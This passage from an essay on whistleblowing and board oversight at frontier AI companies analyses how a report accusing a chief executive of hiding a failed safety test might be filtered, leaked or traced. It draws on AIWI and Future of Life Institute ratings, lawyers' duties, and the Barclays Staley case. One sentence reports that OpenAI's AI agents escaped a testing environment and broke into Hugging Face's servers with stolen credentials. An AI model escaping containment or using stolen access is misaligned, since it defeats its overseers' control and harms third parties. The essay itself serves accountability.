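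Some of the companies' other answers are hard to reconcile with this one. Asked how its function gets the technical expertise to investigate, OpenAI ticked only the authority to consult AI experts inside the company and left blank an option for a budget to engage outside AI experts without management's approval. OpenAI may have meant lawyers when it claimed the power to hire outside experts, but the evaluator's case depends on whether a test was valid, and a lawyer can't settle that alone. An expert inside the company who contradicts the chief executive about a failed test takes much the same risk as the evaluator.

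OpenAI also told the institute that staff could submit reports to a board member or a board committee, which would let the evaluator avoid Compliance. But OpenAI's revised policy, published two months later, lists seven places to report misconduct, none of them a director. The list gives examples, so it doesn't forbid writing to a director. Still, an employee would have to know that this was allowed, find out how to reach a director, and write anonymously.

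The gap between independence and access is wider at xAI. The company said its investigative function could investigate senior management without approval, but it named only the legal department, human resources, a manager and outside authorities as recipients of reports. It said its policy explicitly covered only violations of law. The other three companies all covered breaches of their published safety frameworks and pressure to suppress safety concerns, which closely describes what happened to the evaluator's test.

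Being free to begin an investigation doesn't guarantee being able to finish it. The survey covered approval to begin an investigation, but not who receives a finding against the chief executive.

The institute also scored the companies' systems itself. Some of Future of Life Institute's criteria bear directly on the evaluator's report, with 10 as the best mark:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
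|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Impartial person or department to receive reports | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Independent investigators with AI expertise and resources | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting deception or suppressed safety results | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Public access to the policy | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

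The scores are a rough guide to late 2025. They predate Anthropic's publication of its policy in December, as its zero for public access shows, and OpenAI has since revised its policy. These systems are also hard to judge from outside. Google, for example, has the best score for a separate channel for accusations against executives, but only 2 out of 10 for access to its policy. Google told the institute that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing, but an outsider cannot trace a report through an internal policy.

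Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answers to the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, so an evaluator's report about Hassabis can go to someone senior to him without involving the board. At Google DeepMind, only an accusation against Alphabet's chief executive raises the same difficulty as one against Altman. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, also reports to someone more senior, so a report about him can be handled in a similar way. Neither the institute nor AIWI rated Microsoft.

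### Missing outcome data

AIWI began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with the support of more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and academics. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral) on how much they disclose. A company at Level 0 has disclosed little more than that a policy exists. Level 1 requires publishing the policy, including who is responsible for investigations and how long they take. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice. The ratings measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 1 with a bad policy.

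By December 2025, OpenAI had published its policy and Anthropic had published part of its own. The other four companies had published only fragments or nothing. No company was at Level 2. The Future of Life Institute reached the same result using a different method, and gave every company it scored a zero for measuring effectiveness.

AIWI's suggestions for Level 2 include the number of reports a company receives and resolves, the share that are anonymous, complaints of retaliation, and how many reporters later leave the company. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which AIWI cites, found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Among the AI companies, Anthropic has come closest to publishing such numbers. It informally shared some information about use of its channel during a review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and in its December policy it promised monitoring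 along with internal and external reviews. AIWI hoped Anthropic would publish the results regularly.

Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell how often reports about top executives have reached OpenAI's Audit Committee, if any have. Under the words "may notify", Compliance could be passing on every serious accusation the same day, or it could have never passed on any, so the evaluator has to guess before deciding whether to report.

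Companies have reason to be cautious about publishing, because disclosing "one report about a senior executive, not substantiated" for a single year might lead people to try to identify who made it. A company could reduce that risk by publishing totals over several years, or by reporting only whether every accusation against an executive had reached independent directors within a set time. The evaluator most needs the second disclosure, which would identify nobody.

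AIWI also interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies, and a large share didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using them. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone had attended training on how to report. People who talk to a whistleblower support group are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews don't show how common these fears are. But a company that wants reports about its leaders shouldn't notify managers when someone attends the training.

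### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the first account from the Wall Street Journal on 1 October. None of the three is known to have made an anonymous report about Altman, so the case doesn't test the Integrity Line, but it bears on what the evaluator can safely do if the line fails.

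In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI's policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal discussion before they use the hotline. Two employees apparently did so months before the break-in, telling executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI, which relied on the New York Times. The account doesn't establish whether any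 director heard the warning before July. If the warning went no further than the executives, the company's preferred route took it only to people who had an interest in the schedule.

The two sides disagree about why the researchers lost their jobs. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details. Constantin adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in the encrypted messaging app Signal for their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

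The researchers gave their account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies with safety responsibilities at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story to the news site The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor, and wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni was negotiating commitments between companies to keep AI reasoning readable by humans, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

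Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Disappearing messages to an outside researcher could break those rules even if every message was harmless. An AI company also has good reason to protect its model designs. But if the rules for working with METR were unsettled, as the researchers claim, dismissing them was harsh. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let an outsider decide.

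Koch and two co-authors drew a harsher conclusion, that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people over sharing it. On 12 September, Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals followed two days later. The comparison oversimplifies a little, because a company can agree to share information through formal arrangements while forbidding staff to share it privately. It is stronger in Korbak's case, since talking to METR was part of his job.

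For the evaluator, the dismissals show where OpenAI's protection stops. The company's policy protects outside reports made to government bodies such as regulators, law enforcement and Congress. Neither the policy nor SB 53 protects reports to research organisations like Redwood or METR. In the 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies protected disclosures to outsiders, including journalists and civil-society groups, when the internal channel was conflicted or had failed. OpenAI chose the most generous answer, "Full", but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. An employee who relied on the answer and not the note could report to one of these outside groups and wrongly expect protection.

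OpenAI's promise about metadata covers the Integrity Line, but the reported phone checks could still expose an evaluator who used the line carefully and also discussed the failed test with a colleague on a personal phone. The group of teams that would normally investigate an accusation against an executive also investigates suspected leaks, so the same department could handle both a report about the chief executive and an inquiry into the person who made it.

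The board's role is mostly unknown. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had discussed his work between companies with board members and top executives as he carried it out, and had understood that senior people supported it. If so, at least one director could be a witness to whether he had permission. The letter also mentions rumours that a "board-level memo" had been shared, an accusation that OpenAI had never put to the three researchers. Neither side's public account establishes whether directors approved the dismissals, reviewed the investigation or spoke to the researchers before they left.

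Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher with a strong interest in such questions, had joined the Safety and Security Committee only weeks earlier, in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) urged the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered the researchers' letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

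The House Democrats wrote on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman for a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

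## Compliance and legal staff who answer to the chief executive

Under the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, a compliance officer or senior leader opens the evaluator's report and decides what happens next. A recipient who deleted the report would take a serious risk, because the evaluator can ask for updates and report elsewhere if none come. An honest recipient who would rather not confront the chief executive has easier options, each of which leaves a file that looks proper.

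### Six decisions about one report

The compliance officer who receives a report first classifies it. Suppose the report says the chief executive ordered a failed test deleted from a briefing. A reasonable officer might file it under "model testing", because the test is easier to look up than the order. A technical team would then check whether the test was sound, perhaps very thoroughly, but would not ask who ordered the deletion.

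The gatekeeper may also merge the report with another case, which is good practice for most complaints because it spares the same people repeated interviews. Suppose staff have already sent in four complaints about a rushed launch. If the gatekeeper adds the accusation against the chief executive to them, it becomes the fifth item in a file called "launch process", and a director who sees that title has no reason to open it.

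The gatekeeper then rates the report's seriousness. An unsigned report from one person with no documents attached looks weak, so a gatekeeper can honestly rate it "medium". If only "high" cases go to the board immediately, that rating determines whether directors hear about the test before the launch. Rating a report by the strength of its evidence makes little sense at this stage, because nobody has looked for the evidence yet. It would be better to rate it by how much it would matter if true.

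The choice of investigator determines what an investigation can find. Someone on the compliance team may have no authority to open the chief executive's email. If the complaint is about an edited briefing, that person will have to interview the staff who edited it instead. A 60-day deadline gives the investigator a fair amount of time, but it is too long if the complaint concerns a product launch three weeks away.

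During the investigation, the gatekeeper uses the hotline to ask the evaluator for the earlier draft of the briefing. Only two people kept a copy, so the evaluator is afraid to send it and doesn't reply. A month later the gatekeeper closes the case as "unsubstantiated". The label is accurate, since nobody established the facts, but a director could easily take it to mean that the chief executive did nothing wrong.

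Finally, the gatekeeper summarises the case for the directors: "One concern about test documentation. Closed. Process improved." This could all be true and still mislead them. SB 53 gives directors a right to the disclosure itself, so they would not have to rely on the summary, but only if the gatekeeper recognised that the statute covers the report.

If each of the six decisions had an independent 90% chance of leaving the accusation intact, it would still be intact after all six only 53% of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, though. A report filed under the wrong heading will probably get a low rating too, and a gatekeeper who fears the chief executive will tend to err in the same direction every time.

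### The lawyers' client is the company

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites a National Whistleblower Center warning that company lawyers must act in the interest of the company and not of the whistleblower. This is a serious concern for staff who want protection. But the same duty can help a report that accuses the chief executive, because the lawyers owe it to the company rather than to the chief executive.

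The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2022) is a model rule on this duty, which states adopt or adapt. California's version is in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* (2018). The duty to act applies when a lawyer knows what someone in the organisation is doing, and knows or should know two further things about it:

1. The conduct violates a legal obligation to the organisation, or breaks the law in a way that others could reasonably attribute to the organisation.
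2. It is likely to cause the organisation substantial injury.

The lawyer must then refer the matter to a higher authority, and to the highest if necessary, unless the lawyer reasonably believes the organisation's interests don't require it. If the matter concerns the chief executive's conduct, the higher authority is the board.

California used to permit but not require lawyers to report upward. Hinshaw's *Joanna Storey Authors BASF Blog Post* (2020) describes an article in which one of the firm's lawyers argued that the current rule likely requires a lawyer to report an instruction to "bury the evidence". An order to delete a failed test from the directors' briefing is similar to such an instruction.

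The rule covers private and public organisations, so it binds California lawyers at OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not the company is listed. Its main weakness is that it applies only when a lawyer "knows" of the misconduct. A general counsel who has read an anonymous accusation doesn't know that it is true, and could avoid finding out by not investigating. The matter must also relate to the lawyer's own work for the company, so a patent lawyer who hears about the deletion at lunch may have no duty to report it.

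Under the official comments, lawyers must ordinarily accept the organisation's policy and operational decisions, even risky ones, so a general counsel could treat the launch itself as a business decision. Hiding the result from the directors is harder to excuse, because a chief executive owes the company a duty to be honest with its board. A lawyer escalating the evaluator's report would do well to focus on the concealment and leave the dispute over the model's safety to others.

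Another comment allows the lawyer, in some circumstances, to ask the person concerned to reconsider first. This suits an innocent misunderstanding of the law, but here it would alert the accused. Under the same comment, the lawyer may have to take a serious or urgent matter to a higher authority without that conversation. Lawyers may also refer any sufficiently important matter to the board even when they have no duty to, provided they respect client confidentiality. A general counsel who wants to tell the directors about the test may therefore do so, and the rule matters most when the general counsel would rather not tell them.

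A chief executive might respond by firing the lawyer. Under both California's rule and the model rule, lawyers who reasonably believe they were fired for reporting upward must do what they think necessary to ensure that the highest authority learns of the dismissal. Firing the general counsel could therefore lead the board to discover what the chief executive wanted to suppress.

The two rules differ on what a lawyer may do if the board does nothing. Under the model rule, whose wording Washington Courts also use, a lawyer may reveal confidential information outside the organisation when its highest authority fails to address a clear violation of law that is reasonably certain to cause the organisation substantial injury. California's rule does not allow this, but a separate California rule lets a lawyer reveal confidences to prevent a crime likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm.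 That exception might cover the release of a very dangerous model but would rarely cover a misleading briefing.

### Stricter duties for lawyers at listed companies

The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), known as Part 205, set out a more detailed "up the ladder" procedure. The procedure starts when a lawyer becomes aware of credible evidence that would lead any prudent lawyer to think a material violation reasonably likely. The lawyer does not need to know that a violation has occurred. Material violations include serious breaches of fiduciary duty and securities offences, so a chief executive who deceives the directors could commit one without defrauding any investor.

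The lawyer must promptly tell the chief legal officer, or both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then make whatever inquiry they reasonably believe is appropriate. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer then reports to the audit committee, or to another committee made up entirely of directors whom the company doesn't employ. The full board receives the report only if the company has no such committee. If reporting to the chief legal officer and chief executive would be futile, the lawyer may go directly to the directors.

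A company can also set up a special committee for these reports in advance. The committee must include a member of the audit committee and at least two other directors who aren't company employees. It can order investigations, hire experts, and notify the SEC if the company ignores its recommendations. It normally tells the chief executive about a report, but the rule makes an exception where that would be futile.

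Part 205 applies to listed companies, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and can cover lawyers who serve a subsidiary on the parent's behalf. It also applies once a company has filed a registration statement, even before that statement takes effect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore brought the company under the rule before any of its shares could trade. The rule does not cover a private company that has filed no registration statement and has no other reporting obligations to the SEC.

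Even at a listed company, few of the people who handle the evaluator's report would be subject to Part 205. It covers lawyers who deal with the SEC or give securities-law advice on documents filed with it. That probably includes a lawyer checking what Anthropic tells investors about safety testing in its prospectus, but not one reviewing a launch briefing. FindLaw's *SEC Implements Attorney Conduct Rules* notes that the definition excludes lawyers employed in non-legal positions. A compliance chief with a law degree may therefore have no duty under Part 205, depending on the job.

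The rule also says that if the chief legal officer hires a lawyer to investigate, and both reasonably conclude that no violation has occurred, neither has to give the findings to the board. A junior lawyer can satisfy the rule by telling a supervisor, and may take the matter further only if the supervisor fails to comply. The SEC can punish breaches, but the rule gives nobody else a right to sue.

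### The McDonald's ruling

Compliance officers who aren't practising lawyers still have duties if they are senior enough. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster held that corporate officers owe a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility. Earlier Delaware decisions had expressly recognised that duty only for directors.

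The defendant was David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources. Shareholders accused him of harassing employees himself and of ignoring a wider problem of sexual harassment. They alleged that his department disregarded complaints about executives and that staff feared retaliation for complaining. Two rounds of coordinated complaints to the federal employment regulator had each led to a strike, the first in 30 cities. Laster had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, and he let the case proceed.

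Officers must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that bring them the information they need, and must deal with signs of wrongdoing or report them upward. An officer may also have to report a problem outside their own area if it is serious enough (Hughes Hubbard, 2023). These duties extend to chief compliance officers (Jaeger, 2023). They apply to Delaware corporations whether or not they are listed, so they cover senior officers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They don't obviously cover a mid-level employee who sorts hotline reports, although that person's boss would be responsible for how the system works.

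An officer is liable only for acting in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a warning. A compliance chief who understands the evaluator's accusation and suppresses it could be liable, but one who files it under "model testing", or closes it because the evaluator stopped replying, almost certainly wouldn't be. The ruling therefore offers little protection against the cautious decisions that are most likely to stop a report.

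The case against Fairhurst ended soon afterwards. Duane Morris (2023) reports that he escaped liability on "demand futility", which concerns when shareholders may bring a company's claim without first asking its board to sue. Such a claim belongs to the company, and its directors normally decide whether to pursue it. They could sue a compliance chief who hid the evaluator's report from them, but only if they found out.

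### Whom the compliance chief answers to

If professional duties don't reliably get the report to the board, the compliance chief's job security may matter more. A compliance chief who works under the general counsel has to get a report about the chief executive past someone else who depends on the chief executive and may have approved the disputed briefing, though the general counsel has a professional duty to the company. Reporting directly to the chief executive removes that step and gives the compliance chief higher rank, but it makes the accused their direct boss.

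Direct access to the audit committee is better than either arrangement alone. It works best if the compliance chief regularly meets the independent directors without management in the room, because the chief executive would infer from a sudden request for a private meeting that something was wrong. The chief executive could still cut the compliance chief's bonus six months later, so the board should also have to approve decisions on the compliance chief's pay and dismissal. Even then, directors who see the compliance chief a few times a year will be tempted to ask the chief executive how well that person is doing.

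The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells federal prosecutors to ask whether a company's compliance programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". An early version has more specific questions about compliance staff's pay, rank and turnover, whether they report directly to anyone on the board, and how often they meet the directors. A summary by the law firm Wiley, *DOJ Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, adds the question of whether an investigation went high enough in the company.

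The guidance applies to private and listed companies, but it only helps prosecutors decide how to treat a company suspected of a crime. It doesn't require a particular reporting line. The National Law Review observed that the guidance left open whether a compliance officer could report to the general counsel or also hold that job, while the federal health department's inspector general has long wanted the roles separate. Corporate Counsel's *Don't Divorce the GC and Compliance Officer* defends combining the roles, but acknowledges that the federal sentencing guidelines give companies extra credit when the person who runs compliance has direct access to the board.

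Companies differ in whom their compliance chief reports to. An older PwC survey, which Corporate Compliance Insights quotes, found that 27% of compliance chiefs reported to the general counsel and 34% to the chief executive. In another older survey, described by Global Legal Post, 41% of respondents reported to the general counsel. That study favoured separating the two jobs, yet found that general counsels who also ran compliance had more effective programmes than independent compliance officers. A programme can train staff and prevent bribery effectively but still handle an accusation against the chief executive badly, so the finding is weak evidence about the evaluator's case.

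Research does not clearly support promoting the compliance chief either. *To control or to compromise?* compared the seniority of companies' compliance chiefs with violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Companies with higher-ranking compliance chiefs were more likely to have violations, and they paid higher audit fees even when they had no violations. The study concludes that promoting the compliance chief may enable more aggressive policies. Another explanation is that companies facing a high risk of bribery give the job to someone more senior. The study also measured rank, not independence, and a senior compliance chief is not independent if the chief executive can dismiss them.

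The law professor Vikramaditya Khanna has reviewed the wider research on corporate wrongdoing, along with proposals for a compliance chief who reports directly to the board. These studies did not test what happens to reports about chief executives, so the argument for board control in the evaluator's case is based mainly on incentives.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whom its compliance chief reports to. When OpenAI appointed Scott Schools as chief compliance officer, it said he would "collaborate with our Board of Directors", which could mean anything from monthly private meetings to an occasional presentation. Job advertisements show that OpenAI's compliance counsel and the programme manager who helps track investigations report to the chief compliance officer. AIWI's January assessment called the team's independence from Legal, human resources and executives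 "ambiguous".

Anthropic's Integrity & Compliance function is still building its systems, according to the company's advertisement for a *Corporate Compliance Officer*. Another advertisement, *Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead*, lists experience presenting compliance reports to senior leadership, internal audit or board-level bodies. That suggests the function has some contact with directors, but doesn't show who can dismiss its head.

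### The case for sorting reports in-house

In-house staff have advantages in handling complaints. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm's advice to companies, points out that employees may raise valid concerns without knowing the costs and competing priorities behind a decision. A compliance officer who understands the launch process might discover in an afternoon that a second test found no problem, while an outside lawyer might need a week to learn which test the evaluator meant. In-house staff can also spare directors from reading complaints about parking or an unfair performance review.

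These advantages shrink when compliance and legal staff answer to the accused. If they ask colleagues for context, they may alert the chief executive. Insiders can act quickly, which is a reason to have them preserve the two drafts of the briefing immediately, but sending the report to the audit committee chair takes only a few minutes and needn't wait for their findings. The need to filter reports is an even weaker argument, because accusations against the chief executive should be rare.

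Some employees might learn to mention the chief executive in every complaint to get the board's attention. Directors could hire their own lawyer to sort those reports, though this would cost money and cause some delay. The directors would still need technical help from inside the company. Debevoise recommends outside counsel for "a level of independence", as well as a team with AI expertise or access to consultants who have it. In the evaluator's case, the outside lawyer should take instructions from the independent directors, and in-house experts should explain the test but not decide whether the directors hear about it.

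Debevoise also advises companies to take vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because even a mostly baseless one may contain a legitimate concern. With an ordinary complaint, a gatekeeper can do this by making a few calls before deciding whether to escalate it. If the complaint names the chief executive, the gatekeeper should send it to the independent directors before making any calls.

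## Keeping a report from the person it accuses

Even if a gatekeeper sends the evaluator's report straight to the independent directors, the chief executive can hear of it from an assistant, a board paper or a lawyer's invoice. A company therefore has to hide the report itself from the chief executive, as well as the reporter's name. A report can stay secret even when the directors know who wrote it. Ilya Sutskever let OpenAI's independent directors know who he was when he sent them his evidence against Altman in 2023, but he used disappearing messages to stop the evidence from spreading.

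Companies usually focus more on protecting the reporter's name than on keeping the report from the person it accuses. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021), a voluntary international guideline, distinguishes open, confidential and anonymous reporting. In confidential reporting, the recipient knows who the reporter is but tells only people who need to know. In anonymous reporting, the recipient never learns the name. These categories don't specify whether the accused may read the report.

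### How a hotline hides a name

On a typical hotline, the evaluator opens an outside vendor's web page, types the report and receives a case number and a password. The vendor passes on the text but not the internet address or phone number it came from. The gatekeeper posts any questions under the case number, and the evaluator logs in later to answer.

Anonymity depends on the vendor keeping its promises, and the vendor's customer is the company. The evaluator's equipment may be a bigger risk. A work laptop can record every page its user visits, and an attached file may contain the name of whoever saved it. Some companies give each recipient of a sensitive document a slightly different copy, so that a single leaked page can be traced to the person who received it.

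*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process, which would let employees check these things for themselves. Newspapers already receive leaks through SecureDrop, a system that comes close to this. Anyone can inspect its code, and sources connect through Tor, a network that hides their internet address, so the newspaper can't reveal it. An AI company could do the same and encrypt each report so that only chosen directors can open it, which would also keep the vendor and the company's IT staff from reading it.

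### What the content gives away

Software cannot hide what the evaluator knows, and that knowledge can identify them. Suppose only six of the company's 3,000 employees knew about the failed test. Two of the six were on leave when someone deleted it from the briefing, and one of the remaining four had openly objected to the launch. The chief executive thinks the objector is five times as likely as each of the other three to have written the report.

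| What the chief executive learns | Possible authors | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used the hotline | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| The report describes the failed test | 6 | 17% |
| The author saw the deletion, which rules out the two on leave | 4 | 25% |
| One of the four had objected openly | 4 | 63% |
| The author sent in the earlier draft, which only the objector and one colleague had kept | 2 | 83% |

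The 63% is five divided by eight, because the objector counts five times and the other three count once each. The factor of five is a guess, and a factor of two would give 40%. An objector might also be less likely to write anonymously, having already spoken up. But the chief executive can leave someone off the next project without being certain that they wrote the report.

A wrong guess about who wrote the report can still do harm. If the evaluator who wrote it is the quiet colleague who kept the draft, the objector may suffer for it instead. ISO extends its protections to "perceived whistleblowers" and counts a careless failure to prevent harm as mistreatment.

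An investigator can make the guessing harder by asking for every launch briefing from the past year instead of just the disputed one, and by interviewing everyone who worked on the launch. Cutting details from the report also helps but makes it less useful to the directors, so they should get the full text and anyone else who has to help should get a paraphrase. The best protection is to keep the chief executive in the first row of the table, or out of it, for as long as possible.

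### Jes Staley and the Barclays letters

The chief executive of Barclays, the British bank, had a copy of an anonymous letter about himself within two days of its arrival, according to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks.

On 21 June 2016, a Barclays director received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer, who claimed to be a long-term shareholder, raised personal concerns about a senior employee the bank had hired and questioned the hiring process. The writer also brought up the role of Jes Staley, the chief executive, in dealing with those concerns at a previous employer, and said that other directors were getting copies, but not Staley. The bank's compliance department opened a whistleblowing case.

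Staley had the letter anyway by 23 June, and two senior colleagues asked him to address the board about it. He did so as the investigation was beginning, and emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank. The next day a second letter with similar concerns, apparently from employees, reached the bank in New York. It was signed "Concerned FIGers", after the bank's Financial Institutions Group (Hamblin, 2019, *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*). The signature narrowed the likely writers from the whole bank to one division.

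Staley believed that former colleagues outside Barclays were running a malicious campaign. On 28 June he asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written to the board. At a meeting the next day, attended by the head of compliance and the general counsel, senior colleagues advised him not to pursue this, and he accepted the advice. Barclays' *Statement re FCA and PRA investigations* (2017) describes his first request as covering both letters, but the PRA found that he had not asked about the New York letter because it seemed to come from staff.

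Over the next ten days, compliance staff kept Staley informed about a case in which he was both a subject and a witness. He received the monthly whistleblowing report, which summarised the two cases. On 8 July, Compliance told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared unsubstantiated. Staley took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. On 11 July, without checking this, he told the security staff that he had clearance to resume the search.

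A Barclays analyst in the United States then got help from the Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail. Hamblin reports that the bank described the letter to an inspector as "a threat to the bank" and mentioned possible criminal activity, although the letter was about a hiring decision. By 27 July Staley knew when and where the author had bought the postage, and what it cost. The next day he attended a meeting where the board approved new terms for a committee, including a duty to ensure that management could handle anonymous disclosures from anyone. The security staff then looked for video of the purchase but couldn't get it. The search ended in early August without anyone having stopped it.

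The board learned of the search only in early 2017, when an employee raised a concern about the bank's whistleblowing procedures. The deputy chairman, Sir Gerry Grimstone, led an investigation by an outside law firm, and the board notified the regulators. Barclays announced that Staley had "honestly, but mistakenly" believed he was allowed to identify the author. The board reprimanded him in writing, promised a large cut in his variable pay, and said it had unanimous confidence in him. Hamblin puts the cut at £500,000.

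In May 2018 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's other main financial regulator, fined Staley a combined £642,430. Each set its fine at 10% of his relevant annual income, then cut it by 30% because he settled early. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, announced that Barclays would also have to report to the regulators every year until the end of 2020. The reports had to include accusations against senior managers and any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In December New York's financial regulator fined the bank itself $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). Staley's later ban from senior roles in finance, which the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) confirmed, concerned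 a different letter.

The finding that Staley made an honest mistake is plausible, partly because people warned him in a way he could have misunderstood. Hamblin reports that Compliance kept no record of the warnings, and that the bank's whistleblowing training exempted its directors and most senior managers. A written order from the board not to look for the author would have been much harder to misunderstand. But the board couldn't have known it needed to give one, because the colleagues who stopped the first search apparently didn't tell the directors about that search.

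### Recusal rules

Barclays left it largely to Staley to notice that he had a conflict of interest. New York's regulator later issued guidance on whistleblowing programmes, and its ten elements include "procedures for managing conflicts of interest", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019). For a report about a chief executive, those procedures should work without anyone having to make a brave decision when the report arrives.

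Software can partly automate keeping a report from the person it accuses. The hotline form can include a question about whom the report concerns, and the system can then block those people's access and send the report to someone else. This fails if the person filing the report skips the question or writes "leadership", so the vendor's staff should also read each report before releasing it. If an administrator who works for the chief executive can change the routing settings, the audit committee should have to approve each change, and the system should log it.

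SB 53's exception for accused officers doesn't specify who should receive the report instead, so the company should choose that person in advance. The chair of the audit committee is a sensible choice, with a second independent director as a backup. The report should not reach the chair through the company's email system, because the chief executive's staff run it.

The directors' own records could reveal their investigation. Ordinary board minutes go to every director, including the chief executive, so the independent directors should meet separately, keep their own minutes, and have their lawyer store them. The lawyer's bills need the same care, since an invoice for "investigation of CEO" could reach the finance chief. A chief executive who sits on the board may also claim a director's right to see company records, but a committee with its own lawyer and files can more easily refuse.

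Recusal has to cover the people around the chief executive too. Staley's chief of staff attended the meeting of 29 June, and his office asked the whistleblowing team how it was treating the letters, got an answer, and later supplied a copy of the envelope. His staff were doing their jobs, and none of this required bad faith. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Internal Investigations of Organizations* (2025), the Indian edition of an ISO guide, would restrict information to people with a legitimate need for it, and give them only as much as they need. An accused person's assistants have no such need. A deputy who normally stands in for the chief executive shouldn't do so here, because deputies take instructions from the person they replace.

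Barclays' policy allowed the bank to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if the whistleblowing team had found the allegations both false and malicious. Staley, the chief executive, reached that conclusion himself before anyone had finished investigating. At an AI company, if the chief executive is accused, only the independent directors should be able to make that finding, and security staff should refuse any request to trace a reporter unless the directors have approved it in writing.

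### When the usual alternative fails

Sometimes a report implicates every senior officer, for example because the whole leadership team agreed to delete the failed test. The directors can't use the general counsel or the compliance chief in that case, and will need outside lawyers from the start. They will also need someone to copy emails and test records from systems that the accused control. If an IT administrator does this, a written order from the board would give them something to show a boss who asks. If the report also accuses the independent directors, no internal route is left and the evaluator should go to a public authority.

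Reports that name nobody are more common than reports that name the chief executive, and easier to mishandle. If the chief executive could have ordered or known about the conduct, the person sorting the report should route it as though it named the chief executive. This will sometimes keep the chief executive from learning about a problem that someone else caused and that the chief executive could have fixed quickly. That drawback is tolerable if the company limits the rule to reports that someone misled the board or broke a safety commitment. If the directors find after a day or two that the chief executive wasn't involved, they can pass the report on.

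The alternative recipient may also be a relative of the accused, as Anthropic's president is of its chief executive, or an old friend who still counts as independent. Sending the report to two directors helps, since both would have to agree to bury it, and the form could let the evaluator exclude either of them. On a small board where everyone is close to the founder, only a copy sent outside the company offers much protection, because the chief executive's friends couldn't stop an outside organisation from speaking publicly. Saunders suggests an independent organisation with enough credibility to announce, without revealing the details, that it has received several confidential concerns and thinks the company is acting irresponsibly.

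### What the accused is owed, and when

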